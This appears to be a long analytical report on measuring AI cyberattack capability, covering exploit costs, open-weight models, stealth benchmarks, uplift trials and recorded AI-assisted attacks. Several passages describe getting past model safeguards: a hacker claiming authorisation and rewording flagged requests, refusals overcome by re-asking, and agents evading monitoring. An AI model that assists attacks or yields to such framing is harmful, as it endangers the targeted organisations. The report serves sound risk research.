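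Two models on one network can't establish a trend, partly because the cost of a single run varies so much. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run cost about $50, according to Engadget, less than a third of its median. At around $10 an hour, its longest run would have cost nearly $600, more than the older model's median. If costs varied as widely as running times did, and equally for both models, a rough 95% interval for the fall in cost would be about 15% to 80%.

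The fall may also be specific to these models or this network. Diario TI reports that the $168 figure uses OpenAI's public prices, which the company sets for commercial reasons and can change at any time. GPT-6.2 Astra may also have been more efficient at attacking Zero Energy, which had a misconfigured router, than it would be elsewhere.

### What a smart-contract exploit costs

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers money automatically. Its code is usually public, and attackers who exploit a flaw in it can often steal funds directly, so researchers can compare the cost of an attack with the amount they would steal. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme and the research programme MATS, built SCONE-bench, the collection of 405 exploited contracts in Epoch AI's cyber index.

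The agent gets a contract's source code and a private copy of the blockchain from before the theft. It has 60 minutes to write a script that increases its balance by at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency, a threshold that excludes trivial trading profits. All attacks ran in simulation.

Ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, or 51%, with eight attempts at each. Since the models might have read about the older thefts, Xiao and colleagues also reported results for contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, or 56%. Opus 4.5 did best, exploiting 13 of 20. A year earlier, models had exploited only 2% of the recent contracts.

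The researchers instead emphasise that the simulated takings from recent contracts doubled about every 1.3 months over the year. This trend measures revenue, not cost. Two contracts also accounted for 92% of the value, so a model that exploited those two would have appeared far more capable than one that exploited all the others.

Another experiment gives a better idea of costs, because the agents had no guarantee that there was anything to find. In October 2025, Xiao and colleagues ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known vulnerabilities. The search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, and found two exploitable contracts at an average cost of $1,738 each. The two exploits would have earned an average of $1,847, for an average profit of $109.

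The $1.22 is a reliable average for scanning contracts of this kind, but the $1,738 is very uncertain because it depends on only two finds. If exploitable contracts turn up at random, two finds are consistent with a long-run cost of about $480 to $14,000 per find. The profit is even less certain, because one exploit was worth about $2,500 and the search would have lost more than $2,000 if GPT-5 had missed it.

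Xiao and colleagues call their costs a rough upper bound, because an attacker could avoid scanning many contracts that have nothing to steal. They had already used cheap automatic filters to reduce 9.4 million contracts to 2,849, and stricter filters might lower the cost further. But their figure, like most benchmark costs, covers only fees for using the model.

Competition can also raise the cost per find, even as scanning gets cheaper, because more people searching will leave fewer exploitable contracts for each to find. Four days after the agents found one of the two flaws, a real attacker independently exploited it and took about $1,000. Someone else rescued the money from the other contract.

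SCONE-bench also compares four generations of Claude models. The median number of tokens per successful exploit fell by 70.2% in under six months according to the article's text, but by 65.8% according to a chart caption. The caption also gives an average fall of 22% per generation, which would compound to only 53% over three steps if the falls were even. The researchers conclude from the 70.2% figure that an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many exploits for the same computing budget, but the 65.8% figure would imply about 2.9 times as many.

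Either number holds only if the price per token and the success rate stay the same. The success rate matters because the comparison counts only successful runs, so if newer models also fail less often, the true saving is larger. But newer models may succeed on harder contracts that take more tokens, which would raise their median token count and hide some of their improvement. Comparing only contracts that every generation exploited would avoid this problem, but would leave out those that only the newer models could exploit.

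A 2024 estimate put the cost of using GPT-4 at $8.80 per exploit. This figure is now mainly of historical interest. It can't be the starting point for a trend that ends at $1,738 or $168 because the targets were different, so the increase doesn't mean that hacking with AI has become more expensive.

### Open-weight models

A new open-weight model can lower the price of a result even if the leading companies charge the same as before. In July 2026, AISI published a comparison of two open-weight models with closed models of similar ability. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

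AISI therefore estimates that leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before V4-Pro and was not the best closed model even then. AISI treats its cyber-range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

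To compare costs, AISI used the tasks that both models in a pair solved on every attempt.

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task | Closed model's cost as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | 45 |

AISI doesn't specify whether the cost per task covers one attempt or all five, but the multiples are the same either way. The two rows are probably based on different sets of tasks, so comparing GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek V4-Pro would be unreliable.

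The cost multiples depend on both token prices and the number of tokens used. On AISI's ranges, the same number of tokens cost about 1.8 times as much with Opus as with GLM-5.2, and 71 times as much as with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Solving the same short tasks cost 2.5 times as much with Opus 4.6 as with GLM-5.2, and 45 times as much with Opus 4.5 as with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the mix of token types was similar, GLM-5.2 used about a quarter fewer tokens than Opus 4.6 on those tasks, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 60% more than Opus 4.5, so DeepSeek's cost advantage came entirely from its lower token prices.

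Tasks that both models always solve are probably among the easier ones, and on those a buyer gains nothing from a more capable model. The comparison also leaves out failed attempts. Suppose that on a harder task each attempt cost the same as in the table, but Opus 4.6 succeeded 90% of the time and GLM-5.2 only 30%. GLM-5.2 would then cost more per success, at $20.40 compared with $16.86 for Opus 4.6. With the same success rates in the other pair, DeepSeek V4-Pro would still be about 15 times cheaper. Including harder tasks could therefore reverse the result for GLM-5.2, but probably not for DeepSeek V4-Pro if it can solve them reasonably often.

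AISI also calculated the costs from each developer's advertised prices rather than from what it paid. It ran the open-weight models through other providers, and it warns that real computing costs may vary. An attacker who ran such a model on their own or stolen hardware would face different costs again. Zhu points out that, across the market, subsidies and strategic pricing can keep list prices far from the cost of supplying a model. A price of $0.28 might therefore partly reflect DeepSeek's wish to win customers.

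There is little later evidence on the lag. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found in July 2026 that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks, but AISI's summary doesn't give the gap in months. By late October, AISI's blog listed no cyber assessment of a newer open-weight model.

According to Help Net Security, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, has nevertheless used the lag to forecast that open models will probably match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027. He put the lag at four to six months. Andrew Strait, an AISI official, gave a similar estimate in June, saying that open models might be only five to seven months behind, according to Figueiredo (2026).

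The forecast year doesn't depend much on the exact lag. Adding 4 to 7 months to the release dates of the two Astra models gives a range from January to June 2027, and the older lag of 10 months gives September at the latest. The forecast assumes the lag will hold after an unusually large advance, and AISI cautions that its estimate can't be used to predict whether open models will match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, an open model should have matched them between August and November. Kimi K3 was released too early to test this, so an assessment of the best open model from late 2026 would be valuable evidence.

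### What a sound price series would need

The cyber comparisons so far would imply wildly different rates if each one continued for a year.

| Comparison | Fall | Months between releases | Implied fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, cost of solving Zero Energy | 61% | about 2.5 | about 90-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to GLM-5.2, cost per task | 60% | 4 | about 15-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost per task | 98% | 5 | about 9,000-fold |
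| Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, tokens per successful exploit | 66% to 70% | just under 6 | about 9-fold to 11-fold |

Two of these rates are close to the 5-fold to 10-fold annual fall that Gundlach and colleagues found on general benchmarks, but the rates vary so widely that the agreement may be a coincidence. Researchers also tend to publish cost comparisons when the difference is striking, which would bias this collection towards fast falls.

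A sound series would follow the same tasks for several years and record, for each month, the lowest cost at which any available model could solve them:

price of a result in month *t* = lowest value of (spending on all attempts / number of successes)

The search for the lowest price should include cheap models, different reasoning settings and different token budgets, because an attacker can choose among them. Each combination needs enough attempts to give a reliable success rate. Otherwise the combination that looks cheapest will often be one that happened to succeed early, and the series will be too low.

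Evaluators would also need to record fresh input, cached input and output tokens separately, and apply that month's prices. Zhu's failed attempt to calculate a price per task shows why they have to do this when they run the test. Archived web pages preserve old prices, but usually not how many tokens a model needed for a task.

Such a price index can't include a task's change from impossible to possible, because a task has no price until some model solves it. For Zero Energy, that change was the most important one. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of tasks that at least one model can solve alongside the average price of solving them. They would also have to keep adding harder tasks as the old ones became trivial.

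No evaluator appears to have published a series like this for cyber. AISI is probably in the best position to produce one, because it keeps a set of 70 short tasks for comparisons over time. If its records include the types of tokens used, AISI could calculate what each success would have cost at the prices of the time. Its low token cap would exclude expensive successes on long tasks, but the series would cover many models from several companies.

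## Comparing test conditions with real targets

Even a reliable price series would only show what it costs to pass a test. A real attack includes work that the test leaves out, which may be harder than the part the model did well.

An analyst can judge how far a benchmark result applies to real targets by listing every step an attacker must take to reach a particular goal, then marking the steps the benchmark tested and any help it gave the model. The analyst can then look for the *bottleneck*, the step that still limits the attack. A result matters most if it removes the bottleneck and least if it speeds up something the attacker could already do easily.

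Suppose the steps that a model can do make up a share *s* of an attack's cost, and the model does them for a fraction *r* of the old price. Then

new cost / old cost = 1 − s × (1 − r)

If writing the exploit is 40% of an attack's cost and a model does it for a hundredth of the price, the whole attack becomes about 40% cheaper. Even a free exploit could not reduce the cost by more than 40%. This calculation applies only to attackers who could already manage every step. The same model makes the attack possible for someone who lacked only the skill to write the exploit, so the bottleneck depends on the attacker as well as the target.

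### A framework built on bottlenecks

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) developed this idea at Google DeepMind in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They started from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's threat intelligence group had recorded. They divided attacks into seven standard phases, from studying the target to achieving the final goal, such as stealing files.

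The paper's method starts with a "basket" of typical attack patterns, like the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation. Evaluators look for the bottlenecks in each pattern by considering four costs to the attacker: time, labour, expert knowledge, and the difficulty of repeating the attack on more targets. They design tests for those bottlenecks and combine the results into an estimate of how much a model lowers the cost of attacking. The paper counts seven patterns, but its table lists six: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, attacks on website databases, and zero-day attacks.

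Rodriguez and colleagues built 50 new challenges and tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 12 of them. That score is now outdated, but the breakdown by skill is surprising. The model solved 40% of the challenges in operational security, which includes avoiding detection, but only 6% of those in exploiting vulnerabilities. They suggest that the operational security tasks were easier because they rarely required long sequences of exactly correct commands.

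The framework's focus on how much AI would save an attacker is appropriate, but the published results are solve rates, which don't measure this, and a heatmap of potential savings. A model that solves 30% of malware tasks might save an expert nothing if the expert finds those tasks trivial. The 12,000 attempts to use AI are also an imperfect guide to bottlenecks, because attackers may not have tried AI where they most needed help.

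### A worked example

GPT-6 Astra's browser exploit from Irregular's FrontierCyber tests is an example of how to apply the procedure. Suppose an attacker wants to copy files from an employee's laptop by getting the employee to open a malicious web page.

| What the attacker must do | Part of Astra's result? |
|---|---|
| Find an unknown flaw in the browser | Yes |
| Build an exploit that runs code inside the browser | Yes |
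| Escape the browser's sandbox | No, the testers had disabled it |
| Get the employee to open the page | No |
| Find and copy the files | No |
| Avoid detection | No |

The sandbox is probably the main obstacle, because the code can't reach the laptop's files without escaping it. Astra completed two steps that normally take great expertise, so its exploit would be valuable to a group that already had a sandbox escape, but a novice with only the exploit still couldn't reach the files.

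Another result from the same tests is closer to a complete attack. Irregular reports that Astra found a memory flaw in a widely used open-source database and used it to run its own code with the database server's privileges. The flaw affected several release lines, including the latest version. An attacker who could connect to a vulnerable server could run commands and read data, so the main obstacle would be finding a server that accepts their connection. Companies can make that harder by keeping their databases off the internet.

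FrontierCyber gives both challenges equal weight in its total of 86, although the database exploit leaves an attacker much less to do. To judge the threat, readers therefore need descriptions of individual successes as well as the total. Irregular adds that Astra was unable to successfully attack fully hardened targets.

### Detection

Benchmarks usually give an agent that triggers a hundred alarms before capturing the flag the same score as one that triggers none. Dawson and Wood (2026) tried to measure the difference in *StealthBench*. They built 14 tasks from mistakes that agents had made during real security work. In one case, an agent found a secret key and included it in a file upload, which exposed the key in the target's logs, and it stopped working within hours.

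Every task has a careful solution and a reckless one. To prove that it can change user accounts, an agent might create a harmless test account or overwrite the real administrator's. Three AI judges check the full record of each run against written rules for the task, and the run fails on stealth if at least two find a violation.

Dawson and Wood analysed 771 runs by eight models. The agents solved the task in 68.4% of runs, but only 43.8% of runs were both successful and clean. The table shows how much the cost per success rises when only clean runs count. The costs cover the agents' runs but not the judges.

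| Model | Solved | Solved cleanly | Cost per solve | Cost per clean solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 87% | 50% | $0.31 | $0.54 |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 53% | $0.32 | $0.55 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65% | 41% | $0.38 | $0.60 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47% | 40% | $0.60 | $0.71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59% | 36% | $0.53 | $0.87 |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 41% | 35% | $0.76 | $0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 54% | $0.72 | $1.08 |
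| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 35% | $1.12 | $2.05 |

Across all eight models, a solve cost $0.54 and a clean solve $0.84, or 56% more. This difference probably understates how much being noisy would hurt an attacker on a real target. The calculation assumes that an attacker can discard a noisy success and start again, but a real company that notices the first attempt may fix the vulnerability.

The test also had no detection software, so it did not measure whether a clean solve would go undetected. Some of the rules concern harm to the target more than visibility. For example, a criminal may not care about overwriting an administrator's account, something a professional tester must not do. Two tasks, which agents often solved but almost never cleanly, account for 42% of reckless solves, so the overall rate depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark includes.

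The differences between models are less reliable than they appear in the table. Dawson and Wood repeated some tasks more often than others to replace failed runs, and for Opus 4.8 most of the extra runs were on tasks it tended to solve cleanly. Giving every task equal weight lowers Opus's clean rate from 54% to 45%, while Nemotron 3 Ultra's stays at 40%. GPT-5.6 Sol ran with its reasoning switched off, so its last place is weak evidence of what it can do.

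The three judge models all agreed on 87.9% of the runs they all scored, but no human experts checked their verdicts, and the study also tested all three models as agents. The agents' prompt never mentioned stealth, so StealthBench measures how careful agents are by default, whereas an attacker would presumably tell them to hide.

Irregular's evasion tasks do test avoiding detection directly. They were the only skill area in its Atomic Challenges where GPT-6 Astra barely improved on GPT-5.6 Sol (52% against 51%). Astra succeeded every time in the other two areas, so the two challenges it never solved must both have been evasion tasks. This suggests that evasion is becoming more of a bottleneck as other skills improve. But the suite has only 22 challenges, and two models from one company are weak evidence of a general plateau.

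An agent's success also depends on how much it knows about the defences. In tests by Rodriguez and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash had to search a large set of files without alerting a monitoring program. It succeeded in 50% of attempts when it could see how the monitoring worked, and in 5% when it couldn't. On a similar task that involved encrypting the files, its success rate fell from 44% to 10% without that information. Real intruders often don't know exactly what a company monitors, so a test that reveals the detection method is probably too easy.

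Every GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so a security team that noticed the agent at the start and removed it within five hours would have stopped every run. According to Help Net Security, the NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the test doesn't prove a model could evade a capable security team. ENTER.CO's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial* reports that the agency believes defenders could detect such attacks if they responded in time. Nobody has tested this on the range, though it is plausible. The test gave the models no reason to avoid detection or work quickly, and they might behave differently against a team trying to remove them.

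### Getting in

If a test begins inside the network, its success rate is only one part of the chance that an attack works:

P(attack succeeds) = P(entry) × P(takeover, given entry)

On Zero Energy, the chance of completing the attack once inside the network was close to 1 for both Astra models. The chance of a complete attack on that network would therefore be roughly the chance of getting in, which the test didn't measure. An attacker with a stolen password may already have access, while one who starts with only a company's name may never get in.

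Tests that involve no people leave out deceiving an employee, one of the most common ways to break into a company. Rodriguez and colleagues identify three bottlenecks in phishing: gathering information about the victim, preparing a malicious file or link, and delivering it. A language model could help especially with the first two, and a typical capture-the-flag score measures neither. Because of this omission, a benchmark can understate the threat as well as overstate it, since persuasive writing may be an easier way in than a software exploit.

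*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses estimates from human experts, and from AI systems imitating experts, of how much AI raises the risk from different kinds of attack. It found an increase in nearly all of its scenarios. The AI estimators often cited personalised emails and research on victims, though in some settings they expected current tools to mislead attackers or slow them down. All of these estimates are judgments about what AI might do. The AI estimators' apparent confidence deserves little weight, because they often gave narrower ranges than the baseline figures they had received.

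### Safeguards

Safeguards can be a serious obstacle for attackers who use commercial models. Claude Opus 5 refused all StealthBench work. When Dawson and Wood ran GPT-5.6 Sol through an outside provider, a content filter blocked 50 of 70 runs before the agent used any tools. They got 69 usable runs after switching to OpenAI's own service with a key for approved security users.

A filter that blocks requests only some of the time doesn't raise the price of an attack much. If 20 of 70 runs get through and each attempt is independent, an attacker needs 3.5 attempts on average to start one run, and blocked attempts cost almost nothing. The greater risk to the attacker is that repeated attempts will draw attention and get the account closed. A filter that blocks every request, or a company that closes accounts quickly, is a much stronger barrier than the refusal rate alone would suggest.

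People can often work around refusals too. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026), about half of the 157 participants had access to AI for a set of hacking challenges. Half of those with AI met refusals, and 40% of those who met refusals needed three or more follow-up requests. The refusals made participants less efficient, but the results don't show how many gave up because of them.

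Refusals also affect defenders. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack on its systems after American models' safeguards interfered. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of Sol for vetted defenders, in August. Unvetted users still face the stricter safeguards, but keeping attackers away from the less restricted model depends on how well OpenAI checks its customers and how well those customers protect their accounts.

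Developers lose most of this control with open-weight models, because monitoring, classifiers and limits on users all depend on controlling access to the model, as The Decoder explains. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused reverse-engineering tasks but complied when asked again. Since open models trail the best closed ones by months, safeguards on closed models mainly give defenders more time.

### Why a benchmark may understate the threat

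Most of the omissions so far make a test easier than a real attack, but some make it harder. For example, a test may leave out the human attacker, who can redirect an agent that is wasting time. When AISI used AI agents to look for misconfigurations in its own cloud systems, the methods that took more human effort gave more conclusive results. This was one short exercise by skilled staff, so it doesn't show how much a novice's guidance would help. AISI's monitoring also flagged some of the activity, including repeated attempts to take on other accounts' permissions.

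An attacker may also have a larger budget or a better scaffold than the evaluator used. Engadget reports that AISI believes the Astra models' capabilities "likely exceed" what it observed on Zero Energy. AISI bases this on unfamiliar research behaviour it saw during the runs. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show how much better the models could do.

Attackers can also choose among many targets, while a benchmark usually measures success on a fixed set. Suppose an agent can take over 2% of companies, and the outcomes are independent. An attacker who tries 100 companies has an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). At $168 per attempt, the model use would cost $16,800, or an average of about $8,400 for each company taken over. A ransomware group that doesn't care which company it hits could profit from an agent that would almost always fail against a particular bank.

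Real networks may also be weaker than the test networks. The NCSC considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks. In an earlier assessment of the threat up to 2027, it predicted a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled attacks and a large number that don't. Both are expert judgments, since nobody can ethically measure the success rate by attacking a random sample of companies.

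The same test condition can therefore make a result too high for one target and realistic for another. Zero Energy has no security team, which is a major omission if the target is a bank with analysts on duty all night, but accurate for a small firm with no security staff.

### Measuring uplift

Uplift studies involve real people, so they can include the confusion, wasted effort and poor prompts that autonomous tests leave out. The strongest cyber uplift study is the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, which AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND. It ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and randomly assigned participants to work on three complete attack chains with or without AI. The available models included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

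AI access produced mostly small or uncertain improvements. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not statistically significant. Novices gained the most on the first questions, which suggests that AI helped them get started more than it helped them finish.

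The lack of significant results is weak evidence that AI made no difference. If half the participants were novices, each novice group had only about 39 people, and a 95% interval for the difference would extend roughly 20 percentage points in either direction. An 18-point benefit could easily be real and still not be statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the two harder chains with or without AI, so those chains provide very little evidence about uplift.

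The models have also improved since then. In a follow-up, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while the human participants were given eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts with no real security knowledge and intervened only when a process hung. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same.

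That conclusion is plausible, but the follow-up had no novice participants and no control group. A novice might choose the wrong target, misread the agent's output or stop after a refusal. Even so, the follow-up shows that the original trial is a poor guide to current uplift, because the main change was from a chatbot that advises a person to an agent that does the work.

Competitions provide more recent comparisons, but they don't randomly assign teams to use AI. In NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest, AI-assisted teams competed against human-only teams. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the 120 AI-assisted teams completed significantly more challenges than the 958 human-only teams. The AI-assisted teams may have been more skilled or more motivated, so AI may not account for all of the difference.

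NeuroGrid's results also seem to conflict with the RAND trial on who benefits. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less-skilled ones, whereas the trial's largest estimated gains were among novices. This may be because skill with AI and skill at hacking are different. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that participants with little hacking experience but a lot of AI experience scored competitively, while those with moderate hacking experience who were new to AI solved few challenges.

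If agents keep needing less direction, skill with AI may also stop being a major limit. Testing this would require another randomised trial, with novices using current agents against networks that people are actively defending. No such trial appears to have been published.

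## Comparing benchmark trends with recorded attacks

Without a trial of what novices can do with current agents, the best evidence is what attackers have done. If AI has made attacks easier and cheaper, the effects should appear in counts of software flaws, records of misuse, prices on criminal markets and reports of break-ins.

Records of attacks are harder to interpret than benchmark scores. Evaluators can compare two models on the same task, but no one can observe how many attacks would have happened in a given year without AI. An attack also enters the record only if someone notices and reports it, so the count can rise because people are looking harder for attacks.

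### Vulnerability counts

Epoch AI's count of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expects the figures to keep growing because flaws often enter the public record some time after they are discovered.

The count depends on how much people search as well as on how good their tools are:

flaws found = spending on searches × flaws found per dollar

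A better model finds more flaws per dollar, but the organisations also spent more on searches. They were partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing software with Mythos Preview, and had credits from the programme to spend. If their spending rose 3.6-fold, that alone would account for the May count, without any improvement in the models. If it rose tenfold, they found 64% fewer flaws per dollar than before. A fair test would give similar organisations equal budgets and assign Mythos Preview to some and an older model to the others.

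The partners' reports are favourable but don't settle the question. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks, but it was describing OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Two partners also said that the model could combine minor flaws into a serious attack. This is a real skill, but it might raise the count of serious flaws just by leading organisations to rate known flaws as more severe.

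The main counterevidence comes from the curl library, where Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had. But the project had reportedly used several AI scanners already, so Mythos Preview could find only what they had missed. Running old and new models on the same early version of curl would be a better comparison. Because curl is so heavily audited, finding few flaws there is also compatible with finding many in ordinary software.

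Even a correct count of discovered flaws would not measure attacks. Companies make their software safer when they find and fix flaws, at least for customers who install the fixes. The spike in discoveries in spring 2026 is therefore good evidence that defenders were using AI on a large scale, but it provides very little evidence about attackers.

### The accounts Anthropic banned

AI developers can directly observe some of the attackers who use their products. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

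Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily.

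The change in behaviour may be smaller than those percentages suggest, because many accounts can cross a threshold when the average score moves only slightly. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), an average rise of about 6 points would be enough to produce the change. The use of individual techniques also changed only moderately. Searching a victim's network for accounts became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while building malware and other tools fell by 12%. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year.

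Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so if Anthropic's records became more detailed, more accounts might have qualified for high scores. The scoring also gives extra points for using agentic tools such as Claude Code, so the growing popularity of these tools could have raised scores by itself. But users of different tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles, which makes it less likely that tool popularity explains the increase.

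The score doesn't measure successful attacks either. Analysts often multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is missing. Guru and colleagues add their three components instead, so someone who has built working malware but has no known victim can still score highly. That is sensible for an early-warning system, but they accept that it makes the score unsuitable for predicting whether an attack will succeed.

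Anthropic also sees only its own users, so its records stop covering attackers who switch to an open-weight model and may miss careful attackers entirely. The study ended just before partners received Mythos Preview, so it can't show whether the jump in benchmark scores in April 2026 changed how people misuse AI.

Ordinary misuse differed greatly from the tasks in the hardest benchmarks. About two-thirds of the 832 accounts used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 used it to move from one machine to others inside a network. The accounts also targeted Active Directory, the system at the centre of Zero Energy, less often than real attackers generally do. The models may have been too weak at these tasks to be useful, or the attackers may already have had tools for them. If the models' weakness was the reason, later studies should find more accounts using AI inside networks as models improve.

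### What AI did and what people did

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's label for the group behind an espionage campaign that the company reported in November 2025. According to Guru and colleagues, the group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts. It stood out because it used a scaffold that connected Claude Code to open-source security tools, so that the model could run commands and choose its next step.

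Two criminal cases became public in 2026. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 against at least 14 companies. The account is based on files that the research group OALABS obtained. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* describes JadePuffer, a ransomware attack that the security company Sysdig investigated.

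| Case | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Mapped the targets, exploited a web server, collected login keys, moved through cloud systems and packaged files | Built the scaffold, set the strategy and directed the final download |
| The 14 companies | Researched exposed services, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, checked access and collected data | Gave vague instructions, claimed to have permission and reworded requests that the models flagged |
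| JadePuffer | Wrote exploit code, stole data and negotiated with the victim | One hacker ran the agents, which automated most of the attack |

GTG-1002 succeeded against real organisations months before any model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. An AI system doesn't have to pass such a test to be useful in a serious attack, because people can choose the targets, take over difficult decisions and abandon networks that are hard to break into. But Guru and colleagues don't report how many attempts failed, so there is no success rate to compare with a benchmark. They also don't report what the campaign cost.

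The 14-company case is evidence about safeguards as well as skill. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker told the models that he was doing an authorised security test, and he got past every objection by softening his wording. Uren concludes that a model can't tell criminal hacking from legitimate testing without knowing more about the user. The case involves only one hacker, and developers have since replaced both models, so newer safeguards may do better.

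The JadePuffer attack succeeded technically but may have earned the attacker nothing. The agent rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds, but an analyst told Axios that the model may have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom and that the victim's data could not be recovered. A benchmark that stops at stealing a file or controlling a machine would have counted the attack as a complete success.

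These cases are probably not typical. OALABS learned so much because the hacker worked from a compromised server and edited his résumé there, which revealed his full name. Careless attackers are easier to study, so the public record may make AI-assisted attackers look less competent than they are. Security companies also have a commercial reason to publicise dramatic cases. The label "AI attack" can mean many things. Engadget mentions an "AI-powered" hack that disrupted a British government department for days, but doesn't specify what the AI did.

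### The price of access

Some criminals break into companies and sell the access to others, such as ransomware groups. The threat-intelligence company Flashpoint reports that the average price of such access fell by 69%, from $1,427 to $439 (Millares, 2026). It also counted 6,256 ransomware victims in the first half of 2026, 45% more than a year earlier.

Flashpoint attributes the lower price to AI agents that automate break-ins. It claims that attackers can afford more attacks, not that each attack has become more likely to succeed. If the figures are right, the access price fell by $988, while the median cost of using a model to take over Zero Energy fell by only $261 between the two Astra models.

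A glut of stolen passwords could have lowered the price of access without help from AI. Flashpoint found 7.4 million computers infected with password-stealing software in the same six months, and about 1.7 billion credentials and similar items stolen from them. AI may have helped spread the infections, but the price doesn't measure how much.

The mix of companies to which sellers offer access may also have changed. Suppose that a tenth of listings cost $10,000 and the rest $475, for an average of about $1,427. If sellers moved the expensive listings to private deals, the open-market average would fall to $475, a 67% drop, even though no company had become cheaper to break into. Tracking the price of access to companies of similar size and type would avoid this problem.

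A fall in demand is less likely, because ransomware victims increased over the same period. But the count can also rise because more victims become public, and the increase depends on what happened in the comparison year. Uren notes that police disrupted several criminal services in 2025 and that such services often recover within months, so some of the growth could be a rebound. Flashpoint also sells protection against these threats, and outsiders can't easily check its data. The figures are consistent with AI making crime cheaper, but they would be almost as likely if AI had played a minor part.

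### Incident counts in Britain

The NCSC publishes annual totals that cover many kinds of attack. The table's figures for the earlier year come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025), and those for the later year come from ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*.

| NCSC count | Year to August 2025 | Year to August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,727 | 1,831 | +6% |
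| Incidents that needed NCSC support | 429 | 337 | −21% |
| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 | −61% |

These figures probably aren't comparable, although they appear to show serious attacks becoming rarer while benchmark scores soared. In April 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the agency was still handling four nationally significant incidents a week and that the rate had been fairly steady since October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). Those six months alone would account for more than 100 incidents, yet the total for the whole year was 80. The NCSC may have changed its definition or counting method.

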